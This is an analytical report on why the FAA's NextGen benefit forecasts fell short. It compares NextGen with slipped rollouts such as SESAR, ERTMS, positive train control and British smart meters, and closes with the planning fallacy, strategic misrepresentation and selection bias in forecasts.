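Some of these studies come from a joint team of FAA and industry experts, whose job is to agree on what an improvement achieved. The team's studies are the most convincing evidence, but they cover only part of the total savings. Of the roughly $2.3 billion in savings that FAA credited to aircraft operators through 2018, its 2021 report bases $623 million on the joint team's method and the rest on FAA's own analyses.

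The FAA forecasts NextGen's benefits by simulating future air traffic with and without it and comparing delays, cancellations and flight times. If the simulation without NextGen includes too many aircraft, the forecast benefit will be too high, and no later measurement will directly expose the error because nobody can observe that scenario.

### How much has arrived

The fairest comparison uses forecasts whose end dates have passed. The FAA's 2016 business case lists several, all in 2015 dollars. One, from the FAA's 2010 plan, was for $22 billion of benefits by 2018. The FAA later measured $6.1 billion for 2010 to 2018, or about $5.8 billion in 2015 dollars, which is 74 per cent less than forecast.

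In its 2013 plan, the FAA forecast $38 billion in benefits by 2020. By the end of 2025, it had measured only about $10 billion in the same prices, a shortfall of at least 73 per cent even with five extra years. By 2016 the FAA had cut the 2020 forecast to $14.9 billion, but the measured benefits hadn't reached that by 2025 either. The measured total leaves out some improvements, so these figures probably overstate the shortfalls slightly, but the omitted benefits would have to be very large to close the gap.

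FAA was slow to report that benefits were falling short. In December 2021, it still told Congress to expect $100 billion in benefits by 2030. Measured benefits had reached only $6.1 billion by 2018, an average of about $0.7 billion a year. Meeting the projection would have required almost $8 billion a year from then on.

The best-known figure comes from DOT Office of Inspector General's *Observations and Lessons Learned From OIG Reviews of the Next Generation Air Transportation System* (2025), which puts the benefits achieved by December 2024 at about 16 per cent of NextGen's "total expected benefits". That phrase could refer to the original forecast or to a reduced one, but it almost certainly means $63 billion, the top of the reduced 2024 range. FAA's *NextGen Annual Report 2024* (2024) gives $12.3 billion of benefits by the same date, which is a little under $10 billion in 2018 dollars,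 and 16 per cent of $63 billion is about $10 billion.

| Forecast used as denominator | Share achieved by December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Original, $213 billion by 2025 | about 5 per cent |
| 2013, $199 billion by 2030 | about 5 per cent |
| 2024 high case, $63 billion by 2040 | 16 per cent |
| 2024 low case, $36 billion by 2040 | 27 per cent |

The benefits delivered are between 4 and 6 per cent of the original forecast, depending on the forecast's price year, which is unknown. That forecast ran to 2025, so the shortfall of about 95 per cent is final. The 16 per cent figure measures progress, not a shortfall, because the FAA has until 2040 to deliver the other 84 per cent.

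To reach FAA's forecast for 2040, NextGen would have to add benefits faster than it did in 2025, when it added $1.2 billion. At that rate, total benefits would reach about $32 billion by 2040. NextGen would have to average $2.2 billion a year to reach the bottom of FAA's current range and $4.2 billion a year to reach the top. FAA expects $37 billion from improvements already in service and the rest from fuller use of Data Comm and from the Terminal Flight Data Manager, which FAA has cut back to 49 airports.

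### Traffic that didn't come

When an airport is close to capacity, each additional flight delays those queuing behind it, so delay grows much faster than traffic. FAA's current range gives an idea of how much this affects benefits. The low case assumes traffic grows by 14 per cent and the high case 31 per cent. Traffic ends up only 15 per cent higher in the high case, but the benefits still to come are nearly twice as large.

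FAA acknowledged in its 2016 business case that actual traffic at the 30 core airports had consistently been below its last several forecasts, often in the first year. FAA still based its benefit estimate on the newest forecast in the same series. It also ran no scenarios with lower traffic or project delays, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *USDOT I.G. Criticizes NextGen Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2017). The article describes a letter in which the Inspector General called the $161 billion estimate "overly optimistic".

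A rough calculation shows that FAA's projected benefits depended heavily on traffic growth. Airlines for America, the trade association of the large US carriers, estimated that delays caused by the aviation system cost passengers $1.8 billion in 2016. Eliminating delays at that level every year from 2015 to 2030 would save passengers about $30 billion. The value of passengers' time made up about two-thirds of FAA's $161 billion, or $107 billion. Some of this came from avoided cancellations and shorter routes, but most of it had to come from preventing delays that would appear only if traffic grew.

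The pandemic then reduced traffic sharply, and in 2025 annual benefits were still only about 90 per cent of their 2019 level, which puts 2019 benefits at roughly $1.3 billion. Even if NextGen had produced nothing from 2020 to 2022, the direct loss would have been about $4 billion. Delays to installation and training will also have reduced later benefits. But the pandemic can't explain the 74 per cent shortfall of 2018, or the FAA's decision in 2017 to cut its forecast to $100 billion.

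### Passengers' time and airlines' money

Passengers' time makes up $8.0 billion, or 58 per cent, of the $13.9 billion in benefits measured by 2025. Savings in aircraft operating costs account for $2.7 billion, fuel for $2.5 billion and safety for $0.7 billion.

The airlines objected to this way of presenting the benefits. In a letter to the Senate's commerce committee, Airlines for America (2017) pointed out that aircraft operators would receive only $4.2 billion, or 32 per cent, of the $13.2 billion that FAA forecast from improvements already completed. Most of the rest was the "hypothetical" value of passengers' time, measured against a projected level of delay. The association also complained that FAA had modelled rather than measured much of the benefit it claimed so far, and that 15 per cent of the $13.2 billion came from programmes older than NextGen.

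The airlines had an interest in the dispute, since the same letter argued for changing how the government runs and funds air traffic control. Flying's *DOT’s Inspector General Questions FAA’s Assumptions on Next Gen* reported that Representative Peter DeFazio accused them of complaining only because the benefits were going to passengers. Airlines for America's own estimate of delay costs also valued an hour of a passenger's time at $46, almost the same as FAA's figure, which makes it hard to object in principle to counting that time as a benefit. Passengers do gain when a flight is shorter, and Congress was spending public money partly for their benefit.

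The airlines' point is much stronger as an explanation of why they were slow to buy equipment. In the FAA's 2016 business case, NextGen returns $3 for every dollar of cost. Excluding the value of passengers' time saved, the ratio is 1.0 and the net present value is minus $377 million. An airline pays for its own receivers and recovers only what it saves or can charge in higher fares. The FAA assumed that by 2030, 74 per cent of the commercial fleet would carry ADS-B receivers and 55 per cent a data link, although airlines were generally free not to buy them. Its estimate of the airlines' costs for this equipment left out training and the income lost while an aircraft is in the workshop.

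Even an airline that expects to benefit from new receivers may prefer to wait before buying them. If receivers let aircraft land closer together, the queue gets shorter for every airline at the airport, including those that didn't buy them. In its 2021 report, FAA acknowledges that such improvements may not give the first buyers enough advantage to justify the expense. If every airline waits for the others, FAA can finish its ground equipment on time and still produce very little benefit.

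Equipage succeeded for Data Comm's en route service. By 2025 more than 8,000 aircraft had the equipment and all 20 centres were providing the service, according to FAA's final NextGen report. Nobody has worked out how much of the overall shortfall is due to equipage. AVweb's account of the July 2025 audit lists uneven adoption by airlines, late deployment and economic changes as factors, but gives no figures for any of them. The auditors also criticised FAA's limited analysis of such outside factors, and FAA agreed to set up a formal process for analysing them by September 2026.

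### Late systems and unused tools

Late deployment can greatly reduce the benefits delivered within a forecast period because the end date is fixed. An improvement due in January 2022 has nine years to produce benefits by the end of 2030. If it arrives five years late, it has only four years and loses more than half its forecast benefit, even if it works perfectly. NextGen projects were delayed by an average of five years, according to the Eno Center for Transportation.

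Just over half of the benefits in FAA's 2016 forecast, $82.2 billion, depended on improvements for which it had not yet approved business plans or funding. FAA expected to deploy these between 2020 and 2025. GAO found that FAA had also postponed six activities from 2025 until after 2030, so any benefits from them would fall outside the forecast period.

The systems also depend on one another. Time Based Flow Management, which gives each arriving aircraft a time to cross certain points on its route, uses data from ERAM and STARS, and the full benefit of the new satellite-based routes depends on Time Based Flow Management. A delay in ERAM can therefore hold up improvements that are otherwise ready. In 2012, FAA had no master schedule showing how its main programmes fitted together, according to Inspector General testimony quoted by Airlines for America.

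Finally, the benefits depend on people using the tools. The FAA credited Time Based Flow Management with $328 million of the $917 million in benefits to airspace users from 2010 to 2016. That is too much to credit to a tool that, according to the airlines, many facilities used inconsistently. The airlines supported the tool and blamed the inconsistent use on short staffing and poor integration with other traffic management systems. Controllers and pilots also need training, and noise complaints from people living under new flight paths have slowed the introduction of some routes.

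In at least two places, the expected savings didn't appear. FAA's business case included a reduction in delays at Las Vegas, but FAA observed an increase there. In North Texas, where FAA had redesigned the airspace around several airports, the joint team's preliminary finding was that the benefits were negligible and in some cases might be negative. Two sites are weak evidence about the other locations, but these results are a good reason to trust observed flights over modelled ones.

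### Has NextGen paid for itself?

The FAA defended its 2016 forecast as conservative because it left out improvements that the agency couldn't yet quantify. By 2025, the agency was instead telling the auditors that NextGen would still give taxpayers a positive return, with $36–63 billion of benefits by 2040 for the $15 billion spent so far.

This comparison is too generous because it sets benefits up to 2040 against costs up to 2024 and leaves out what airlines have paid for equipment. The Inspector General puts the estimated combined cost to FAA and airlines at $36 billion, the same as the bottom of the range. The benefits also arrive late. At the 7 per cent discount rate FAA used in its own business case, a dollar of benefit in 2040 is worth only 36 cents in 2025.

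FAA has since published a more favourable calculation, an independent "Scientific Estimate" of benefits it had not previously quantified. On FAA's chart, the estimated benefits pass the programme's discounted cost of $22.5 billion in 2025, while the measured benefits are about $15 billion.

The case for the estimate is that the FAA measures one improvement at a time, so it could easily miss some of the extra benefit that several improvements may produce together. A more precise aircraft position, for instance, is more useful to a controller who also has good software for scheduling arrivals.

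But the estimate doesn't measure these effects either. It uses only public information and assumes that benefits rise slowly at first, accelerate as more aircraft carry the equipment, level off during the pandemic and then rise again. The total is wrong if that assumption is wrong. FAA describes the values as illustrative and not an official finding. Some of the largest contributions come from WAAS, which FAA commissioned in 2003, while the costs on the chart start in 2007. Interactions can also reduce benefits, since a flight that saves time on its own route can cause delays elsewhere, as Airlines for America argued.

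Measured benefits are therefore the better basis for judging NextGen, and by the end of 2025 they had not covered its costs. If they kept accruing at the 2025 rate and the FAA and the airlines spent nothing more, NextGen would break even at $22.5 billion in the early 2030s.

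## Finding comparable programmes in other sectors

The FAA's programmes may have run late because of something specific to the FAA, such as the yearly vote on its budget. Rollouts by other organisations can show whether the problem is wider, provided they share the features of air traffic control that cause delay. A road tunnel is a poor comparison because, although it can also run over budget, it is useful without thousands of drivers first having to buy special equipment.

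Four features make a programme comparable:

- **Many independent adopters.** The organisation that writes the roadmap doesn't own everything the roadmap depends on, so it has to persuade, pay or compel others.
- **Safety approval.** A regulator has to accept the system, and often has to accept it again after a change.
- **Old systems that must keep running.** Nobody can close the service for a year, so the new equipment has to work beside the old and someone has to maintain both.
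- **Benefits that need most users to join.** The first buyer gains little, so it makes sense to wait.

Europe's air traffic programme and two large railway programmes have all four features. Programmes for smart electricity and gas meters are less comparable, because a faulty meter is unlikely to cause a collision.

### Europe's air traffic programme

SESAR is the technology programme of the Single European Sky, an initiative the EU launched in 2004 to make air traffic control less dependent on national borders. It has many more adopters than NextGen. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Single European Sky* (2017), 37 organisations ran en route control in Europe in 2014, compared with one in the United States. The European organisations employed 56,300 people to handle 10 million flights, while the FAA employed 31,500 to handle 15 million.

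The European Commission's calendar of 2005 had three phases. Planners would define the new system by 2007, develop it by 2013 and deploy it by 2020. The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, compared three editions of the master plan that followed:

| | 2009 plan | 2012 plan | 2015 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target date | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 |
| Capacity or delay | 73% more capacity | 27% more capacity | 10–30% less en route delay |
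| Environmental impact per flight | 10% lower | 2.8% lower | 5–10% lower |
| Cost per flight | 50% lower | 6% lower | 30–40% lower |
| Investment | €32 billion | €20–29 billion | €19–28 billion |

The fall from 50 per cent to 6 per cent overstates the change, because the 2012 goals covered only the early steps of the plan. The 2015 goals also start from 2012 instead of 2005. But the date moved by 15 years over a six-year period, and by the end of 2016 SESAR had validated only 19 per cent of its planned operational improvements as ready for industry to develop. Another 61 per cent were still at the concept stage. The edition that SESAR adopted in December 2024 extends to 2045.

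The original plan allowed 16 years from the start of 2005. Almost 22 have passed, so the slippage ratio is at least 1.37. A ratio based on 2035 or 2045 would be much higher, but it would count changes to the programme as delay. The auditors described the revisions as a change of vision and not purely a delay.

The auditors called SESAR significantly more costly than expected, referring to EU spending on the development phase. The EU had planned to spend €700 million on that phase, and by 2016 it had spent most of the money with only a small part of the plan carried out. It then extended the phase to 2024 and added €585 million. The investment estimates in the table went down, but they are forecasts of what airlines, airports and air traffic organisations would invest. Because they are forecasts and cover different years, they can't show an overrun.

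SESAR's benefit forecast failed in the same way as NextGen's. The 2005 analysis assumed that traffic would grow by 2.9 per cent a year for 30 years. Traffic actually grew by 1.1 per cent a year until 2016, which left it about 18 per cent below the forecast. Later cost-benefit studies also overestimated traffic. Much like the FAA's yearly scores, SESAR's annual reports gave progress as a percentage of each project's latest scope and left out delays against the original deadlines.

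The EU made part of the plan compulsory in 2014, with up to six new functions due by 2025. The European Court of Auditors' second audit, *The EU's regulation for the modernisation of air traffic management* (2019), concluded that this regulation had added value but that the EU's money was "largely unnecessary". Science|Business reported that most of the funded projects would have gone ahead without the money. The regulation helped by reducing what the auditors called "last mover advantage", the gain from postponing a purchase until everyone else has made theirs.

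The organisation in charge of deployment replied that nearly 90 per cent of the regulation was "either completed, on-going or planned". ATC Network's *New report acknowledges value of coordinating ATM modernization through SESAR deployment* gives the breakdown as 28 per cent completed, 44 per cent under way and 17 per cent planned. A scorecard would count only the 28 per cent, though this low figure does not prove that deployment was late, because the first major deadlines were still three years away. The organisation also defended the subsidy, saying that EU grants of €1.3 billion had drawn in €1.6 billion from the industry, but it described the resulting total as the usual level of investment, which rather supports the auditors. The better argument for the grants is that they made organisations invest in the same things at the same time.

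In 2021 the EU replaced the regulation with a revised one whose last deadline is the end of 2027.

An earlier European rule had shown that a mandate can fail when the equipment isn't ready. In 2009 the EU required air traffic centres to offer a data link by February 2013 and aircraft flying at higher altitudes to carry it by February 2015. Connections dropped too often in service, so airlines that had bought the equipment on time couldn't use it properly. In 2015 the EU moved both deadlines back by five years.

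### One train control system for Europe

European countries have about 30 incompatible railway signalling systems, so a locomotive that crosses several borders may need several sets of equipment. The European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS) is meant to replace all of these systems. Equipment on the track sends the train its speed limits and permission to proceed, and a computer on board supervises the driver. ERTMS works only where both the line and the train are fitted with it.

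The first official deadlines, set in 2009, were 10,000 km of line by the end of 2015 and 25,000 km by the end of 2020. The total was about 4,100 km in late 2016, according to the European Court of Auditors' *A single European rail traffic management system* (2017), and 12,400 km at the end of 2024, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Third ERTMS Work Plan* (2026). Four years after the second deadline, Europe had about half the promised distance, so the slippage ratio for that target was at least 1.35. Europe probably reached 10,000 km some time in 2024, which gives a ratio of about 2.3 for the first target. Both ratios are approximate because the counts cover somewhat different sets of lines.

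A separate EU law requires ERTMS on the whole core network, now 62,960 km, by the end of 2030. Railway PRO's *ERTMS deployment in EU Member States remains very slow* reports that 17 per cent is already equipped and that current plans would raise this to about half by 2030. Even that looks optimistic, because the plans add 28,000 km across the wider network in six years, or about 4,700 km a year, while the pace from 2016 to 2024 was at most about 1,040 km a year. The director of the European railways' association told a conference in April that the 2030 deadline is "unachievable" (Mazzola (2026), in *ERTMS Status and Outlook*), and these figures support that view.

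The shares of trains equipped are also hard to compare. The figure rose from 10 per cent in the 2017 audit to 19 per cent at the end of 2024, while the number of equipped vehicles more than tripled, from about 2,700 to 8,730. These numbers imply total fleets of about 27,000 and 46,000, so the two percentages can't have the same denominator.

Nobody can calculate a cost overrun for ERTMS, because the EU made it compulsory without an overall estimate. When the Commission eventually ordered studies, in 2015 and 2016, they estimated that equipping the tracks of the main corridors, 51,000 km in all, would cost €5–18 billion. The auditors estimated €73 billion for the same tracks by extrapolating from Denmark and the Netherlands. Most of the gap comes from what each figure includes. The lower one covers the equipment and its installation, while the higher one adds renewed control equipment, testing,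 staff training and other work needed to make the system usable. Some of that work would have been necessary anyway, since old signalling wears out, and two countries are weak evidence for costs across Europe. Even so, a railway that budgeted only for the equipment would have set aside far too little.

The cost of fitting the system to an existing train doubled between 2018 and 2022, from about €450,000 to €900,000 per vehicle, according to a Commission-backed study described in *Suppliers reject 'limited competition' claim* (Wintle, 2026). The study attributed the increase to national variations, slow authorisation, excessive testing and limited competition among suppliers. The suppliers denied that competition was limited, pointing out that at least seven companies sell the equipment, and blamed customers for asking for extras. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the Commission's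 side agrees with much of it. *Co-operation is key to rapid deployment* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the same study found installing the system project by project had produced more than 150 national variants.

The technical standard also changed about every two years. The auditors reported that upgrading the locomotives in one German freight project to a newer version would cost an extra €270,000 per locomotive on average. In Spain, 55 per cent of the lines already equipped needed upgrading at the time of the audit. The changes penalised early adopters and gave everyone else another reason to wait.

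Whether a railway adopted ERTMS depended heavily on the signalling it already had. Denmark's signalling was obsolete, so in 2006 the country began planning to replace all of it. Germany's system already allowed about 300 km/h, and the country planned to equip only 60 per cent of its corridor lines with ERTMS by 2030. Of the six countries the auditors visited, only Spain and the Netherlands met their 2015 targets. In Spain, ERTMS allows 300–350 km/h, while the national system allows 200 km/h.

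Railways haven't always used the equipment they installed. Polish railways bought trains with ERTMS but could use it on only 218 km of the country's 3,763 km of corridor lines, and ran the trains with it switched off elsewhere. On a busy 45 km line in Switzerland, by contrast, the system let trains run 110 seconds apart and helped cut the journey between Zurich and Bern from 70 minutes to under an hour. So the system helps where a line and all its trains have the equipment. Until recently the old systems had no removal date, which postponed any saving on maintenance. EU law now requires their removal from the core network by 2040.

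### American trains and a moving deadline

Positive train control stops a train automatically if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026) explains that the on-board computer continuously calculates the braking distance from the train's speed, its weight and the slope of the track. The computer warns the driver before it brakes. In September 2008, a commuter train collided with a freight train at Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people. Congress made the system compulsory the following month and set a deadline of the end of 2015.

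By 2013 most railroads had told the government that they would miss the deadline for installing positive train control (GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013)). Two months before the deadline, amid reports that no railroad could comply, Congress moved it to the end of 2018. Railroads could get up to two more years, but only if they had installed all the hardware, obtained the radio spectrum and agreed a schedule with the regulator. In June 2018 the system was working on 66 per cent of the required freight route miles and 2 per cent of the passenger network, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*. As late as February 2020 the regulator considered eight railroads at risk of missing the final date.

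They all met the final deadline. On 29 December 2020, two days before it, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was working on all 57,536 required route miles. But the programme took 146 months instead of the 86 allowed by the first deadline, a slippage ratio of 1.69.

The scope had shrunk as well. The law originally covered about 70,000 miles of track, but railroads could avoid the requirement on some lines by rerouting hazardous chemicals, and in 2012 the regulator accepted a change expected to remove about 10,000 miles. Meanwhile, the estimated capital cost rose from just over $10 billion in 2009 to about $14 billion in 2018, an increase of up to 40 per cent, or up to about 63 per cent per mile, without adjusting for inflation. The 2009 figure is uncertain. That year's estimate was $10 billion in capital plus $850 million a year in maintenance, which is hard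 to reconcile with the regulator's formal estimate in 2010. As GAO summarised it, the 2010 estimate put 20 years of costs, including maintenance, at $9.5–13.2 billion, depending on the discount rate.

The delay in installing positive train control contributed to deaths. In May 2015 an Amtrak train derailed on a curve in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit, killing eight passengers, and investigators said the system would have prevented it. Two more fatal accidents, in December 2017 and February 2018, happened on lines where installation was still in progress.

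Even so, the regulator expected only $90 million a year in safety benefits, about a tenth of the expected maintenance bill. Most deaths on American railways involve trespassers or vehicles at level crossings, which the system doesn't prevent. Congress had reasons beyond the financial return for preventing disasters like Chatsworth. A forecast of another $4 billion a year in business benefits, mainly from running trains closer together and using less fuel, depended on a more advanced system than the one the railroads installed. They chose the cheaper version partly because of the deadline, so "100 per cent complete" did not mean that the railroads had achieved the $4 billion a year.

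Nobody has a good measurement of the benefit of positive train control. The Transportation Research Board's *Impact of Positive Train Control*, a research project begun after installation, still lists a better understanding of the safety gains among its aims. The running costs aren't clear either, because commuter railroads don't have to report them separately, as GAO's *Commuter Rail* (2024) notes.

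### British smart meters

A smart meter sends readings to the energy supplier automatically, so nobody has to visit to read it, and suppliers can offer cheaper power when demand is low. In March 2011 the British government planned to install them in homes and small businesses throughout Great Britain by the end of 2019. It moved the deadline to 2020 and later to 2024, then gave suppliers annual installation targets up to the end of 2025. At the end of 2024 about two-thirds of meters were smart, and the slippage ratio was at least 1.57. The government's cost estimate rose from roughly £11 billion in 2016 to £13.5 billion in 2019.

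Households could refuse a meter, so the suppliers controlled only part of the rollout. Many meters built to the first technical standard also stopped sending readings when the customer changed supplier, and engineers had to move them to a shared national network. In recent years roughly one installed meter in ten hasn't worked as a smart meter, so a count of installations overstates the benefit. But a household with a working meter can start saving before its neighbours have one, and in that respect the suppliers had an easier task than the railways.

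### The ADS-B mandate

The American rule on ADS-B transmitters is the clearest case of a large rollout that met its deadline. In May 2010 the FAA announced that aircraft would need one in much of the country's controlled airspace from 1 January 2020. Owners of private aircraft complained about the price, and some expected a postponement, but the FAA began enforcing the rule on that date, giving a slippage ratio of 1.0.

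The FAA's schedule was fairly generous, at more than nine and a half years. Its rule could also count as a success without every private aircraft complying, because an aircraft without a transmitter only has to stay out of the airspace, whereas a railway line without train control is an unfinished part of the programme. The FAA also made an exception for airlines with older GPS receivers, which could keep them until the end of 2024 although they didn't fully meet the new standard.

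The benefits took longer. Almost four years after the deadline, three of the 20 en route centres still weren't using ADS-B to space aircraft more closely, and the rule didn't require cockpit receivers.

Europe also required ADS-B, but its deadline slipped. The EU first gave owners of existing aircraft until December 2017, then until June 2020, and finally gave some of them until June 2023. The basic technology was the same, so it can't explain the American success.

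### Deadlines, money and specifications

The consequences of missing a legal deadline matter more than having one. ERTMS, positive train control and the European data link all had legal deadlines, so the deadlines alone can't explain the different results. An aircraft owner without a transmitter lost access to busy airspace, while everyone else could keep flying. Congress's first deadline for positive train control, in 2015, wasn't credible because every railroad was going to miss it and Congress could hardly stop the country's trains. The second was better designed, since a railroad could get more time only by showing in 2018 that it had installed the hardware. When countries missed their ERTMS dates, the European Commission negotiated a new plan instead of starting legal proceedings.

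Subsidy doesn't distinguish the programmes that succeeded from those that failed. The FAA offered owners of small aircraft a $500 rebate, a fraction of the usual price of the work. American railways received about $3.4 billion in grants and loans, roughly a quarter of the estimated cost, and still finished five years late. The EU set aside about €4 billion for ERTMS between 2007 and 2020, under 5 per cent of the auditors' €84 billion estimate for the main corridors and their trains. A larger subsidy might have helped ERTMS, particularly for operators that would gain nothing themselves. But the SESAR audit is a warning that the money can also go to people who would have bought the equipment anyway.

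A small, fixed specification is a more plausible explanation for why a programme finishes on time. An aircraft owner had to fit one device that met a published standard, and could do so without waiting for any other owner. By contrast, ERTMS, the European data link and British smart meters all had early versions that needed replacing or repair. Positive train control is harder to classify, because Congress fixed what the system had to do but left the railroads to develop the technology and make their systems work together. That work probably explains much of the five-year delay.

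Having one buyer also helps to some extent. The auditors found that ERTMS is much easier to install outside the EU, where a single railway company usually puts it on a line with no previous signalling. These projects avoid the old equipment as well as the negotiations, so it's unclear how much having a single buyer helps. The FAA was the only buyer of the Advanced Automation System, but the programme still failed.

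The adopter's own interest seems at least as important. Spain wanted faster trains and Denmark needed new signalling, so ERTMS solved a problem they already had. Where adopters gain little, as with positive train control, the rollout needs a rule that someone will enforce. Five cases can't prove this, and several of the explanations overlap, but anyone relying on a roadmap's dates should worry if it has neither an interested buyer nor an enforceable rule.

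### The cases side by side

| Programme | First promise | Status | Slippage ratio | Cost | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SESAR | Deployment by 2020 | Unfinished | At least 1.37 | EU development money raised from €700 million to €1.285 billion | Goals reduced and postponed |
| ERTMS | 25,000 km by 2020 | 12,400 km at end of 2024 | At least 1.35 | No first estimate; fitting a train doubled in price | Clear on some lines, little across borders |
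| Positive train control | Required lines by 2015 | Finished December 2020, with fewer miles | 1.69 | Estimate up by as much as 40% | $90 million a year forecast; no good measurement |
| British smart meters | Homes and small businesses by 2019 | About two-thirds at end of 2024 | At least 1.57 | Estimate up by about a fifth, 2016–2019 | Partial; some meters not working as smart meters |
| US ADS-B transmitters | Rule in force January 2020 | In force on time | 1.0 | Owners paid; no total here | Closer spacing at 17 of 20 centres by September 2023 |

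These ratios don't come from a fair sample of large rollouts, so their average would be a poor forecast for the next one. The European Court of Auditors states that it chooses subjects partly by the risk of poor performance, along with the money involved and the public interest. A programme that finishes quietly may never get its own report, which makes it much harder to find. The ADS-B mandate is in the table because it succeeded, so it offsets this bias a little, but it wasn't chosen at random either. A fair sample would include every programme approved in a given period and follow each one to completion or cancellation.

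## Judging why a forecast is wrong and in which direction

Most of the rollouts described so far ran late, and their roadmaps could have been wrong for several reasons. The planners may have been too hopeful, or they may have expected trouble and published the earlier date anyway. Even if every planner was honest and unbiased, the people choosing between plans may have picked the ones whose cost estimates happened to be too low. Forecasts can also be too pessimistic, as official projections of solar power were for years, by a wide margin.

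### The planning fallacy

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own project to go better than similar past projects did. A planner can estimate a finish date by adding up the time each step will take, or by checking how long similar projects took, which forecasters call the outside view. Most people add up the steps and tend to imagine each one going well.

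In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 university students who were close to finishing a thesis when they would hand it in. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, a slippage ratio of 1.64 counted from the day of the question. These figures leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. The students had also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by that date.

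In the next experiment, students predicted when they would finish ordinary tasks, such as writing an essay or repairing a bicycle. They were 74 per cent sure of meeting their dates for academic work, but met only 37 per cent of them. The researchers told some students that they would check the predictions. This made no difference, so the students probably weren't just trying to make a good impression.

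When students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a project, 71 per cent of their remarks were about how they would do the work and 3 per cent were about what might go wrong. Only 7 per cent were about past projects, although most students could recall one that had run late. They attributed their own delays to more temporary and specific causes than their friends' delays. Agencies explain delays in a similar way. The FAA, for example, blamed the pandemic for most of the delay to the Terminal Flight Data Manager. The pandemic did cause disruption, but a schedule that assumes no similar disruption will occur is too optimistic.

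The students' optimistic bias disappeared when they had to connect their past record with the new task. For a computer assignment, a control group predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. Students who first recalled when they usually finished such work did little better. A third group also had to describe how they might finish the new assignment at their usual time. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. Their individual predictions were no more accurate and still missed by about two days on average, but some were now too early and others too late. Looking at past projects can therefore correct the average of many forecasts without showing which project will be late.

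A student's computer assignment is very different from a national air traffic system, but having colleagues to correct them may not help professional planners much. The Psychologist describes an experiment in which people thought more positively when they estimated times in a group, for instance about their team-mates' ability. According to *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, which draws on earlier experiments, paying people for accurate predictions reduces the bias, while paying them to finish quickly makes it worse.

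Even a planner without this bias will be late on average if the roadmap gives only the most likely date. Suppose a system has a 60 per cent chance of taking five years, a 30 per cent chance of taking seven and a 10 per cent chance of taking twelve. The most likely duration is five years, but the average is 6.3.

Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed Swedish road and rail projects from their first appearance in the national investment plan until they were ready for construction. The most common change in cost was close to zero, but the average was an increase of almost 60 per cent, because a minority of projects became far more expensive.

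### Strategic misrepresentation

Strategic misrepresentation means making a forecast deliberately favourable to win approval or money. The best-known argument that it happens comes from Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*. They compared the construction costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates available at the time of the decision to build. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86 per cent of projects. The average overrun in constant prices was 28 per cent overall, 45 per cent for railways and 20 per cent for roads.

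In "Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects: Error or Lie?" (2002), Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl argued that honest mistakes would include overestimates as well as underestimates, and that forecasters would learn from them. But most of the forecasts they studied were too low, and overruns were about as large at the end of the 70-year period as at the start. They concluded that lying was the best explanation, although they didn't claim to have proved it.

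Martin Wachs, a planning scholar, gathered more direct evidence by interviewing officials, consultants and planners about American public transport projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recount that many told him they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's cost estimates and raised its passenger forecasts because a local politician wanted it built. The interviews show that misrepresentation happens, but not how common it is, because Wachs studied few projects and acknowledged that most of the evidence was circumstantial.

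Errors that all favour approval are another possible sign that incentives have biased a forecast. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that railways cost on average 44.7 per cent more than forecast and carried 51.4 per cent less traffic. Road traffic forecasts were too high about as often as too low. American cities compete for federal railway grants, while states receive most highway money by formula, so railway promoters have more to gain from an optimistic forecast.

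A forecast is misrepresentation rather than optimism if its author doesn't believe the published figure, which outsiders can rarely check. For example, the FAA's 2021 report to Congress gave 2025 in the text and 2030 in an appendix. Someone at the FAA clearly knew the later date, but the agency could answer that 2025 meant one working site for each system. Outsiders can more easily find out what an author gains from a favourable forecast and loses if it proves wrong, whether the author is an AI company or a railway promoter.

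The Swedish figures are a reason not to assume that low estimates are deliberate. Eliasson points out that the Swedish Transport Administration has little to gain from them, since its budget depends on the national total and not on individual projects. Its costs still rose by almost 60 per cent during planning. Eliasson is affiliated with the Administration and so isn't neutral, but the budget argument is sound. Local politicians and businesses who wanted a particular road had a much stronger motive to keep its estimate low.

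### Selection

Honest forecasting errors average out across all proposed plans, but not across the approved ones. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, used this point to argue that a one-sided pattern of overruns need not come from biased forecasts.

Suppose an agency is choosing between two plans, each of which would really cost $100 million. The estimators make honest errors. Each estimate is equally likely to be $80 million or $120 million, so the estimates are right on average. The agency then approves the plan with the lower estimate. There are four equally likely combinations of estimates, and in three of them the lowest estimate is $80 million. The average winning estimate is therefore (3 × 80 + 120) ÷ 4 = $90 million, so the approved project exceeds its estimate by $10 million on average.

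With *n* plans, the winning estimate is $120 million only if every estimate is high. The probability of that is (1/2)ⁿ, so the average winning estimate, in millions, is 80 + 40 × (1/2)ⁿ.

| Competing plans | Average winning estimate | Average overspend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | none |
| 2 | $90 million | $10 million |
| 3 | $85 million | $15 million |
| 5 | $81.25 million | $18.75 million |

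The effect is smaller if some plans really are much cheaper than others, because those plans then tend to be chosen on merit. It also applies to benefits, so an agency that picks the plan with the highest forecast benefit will usually get less than forecast.

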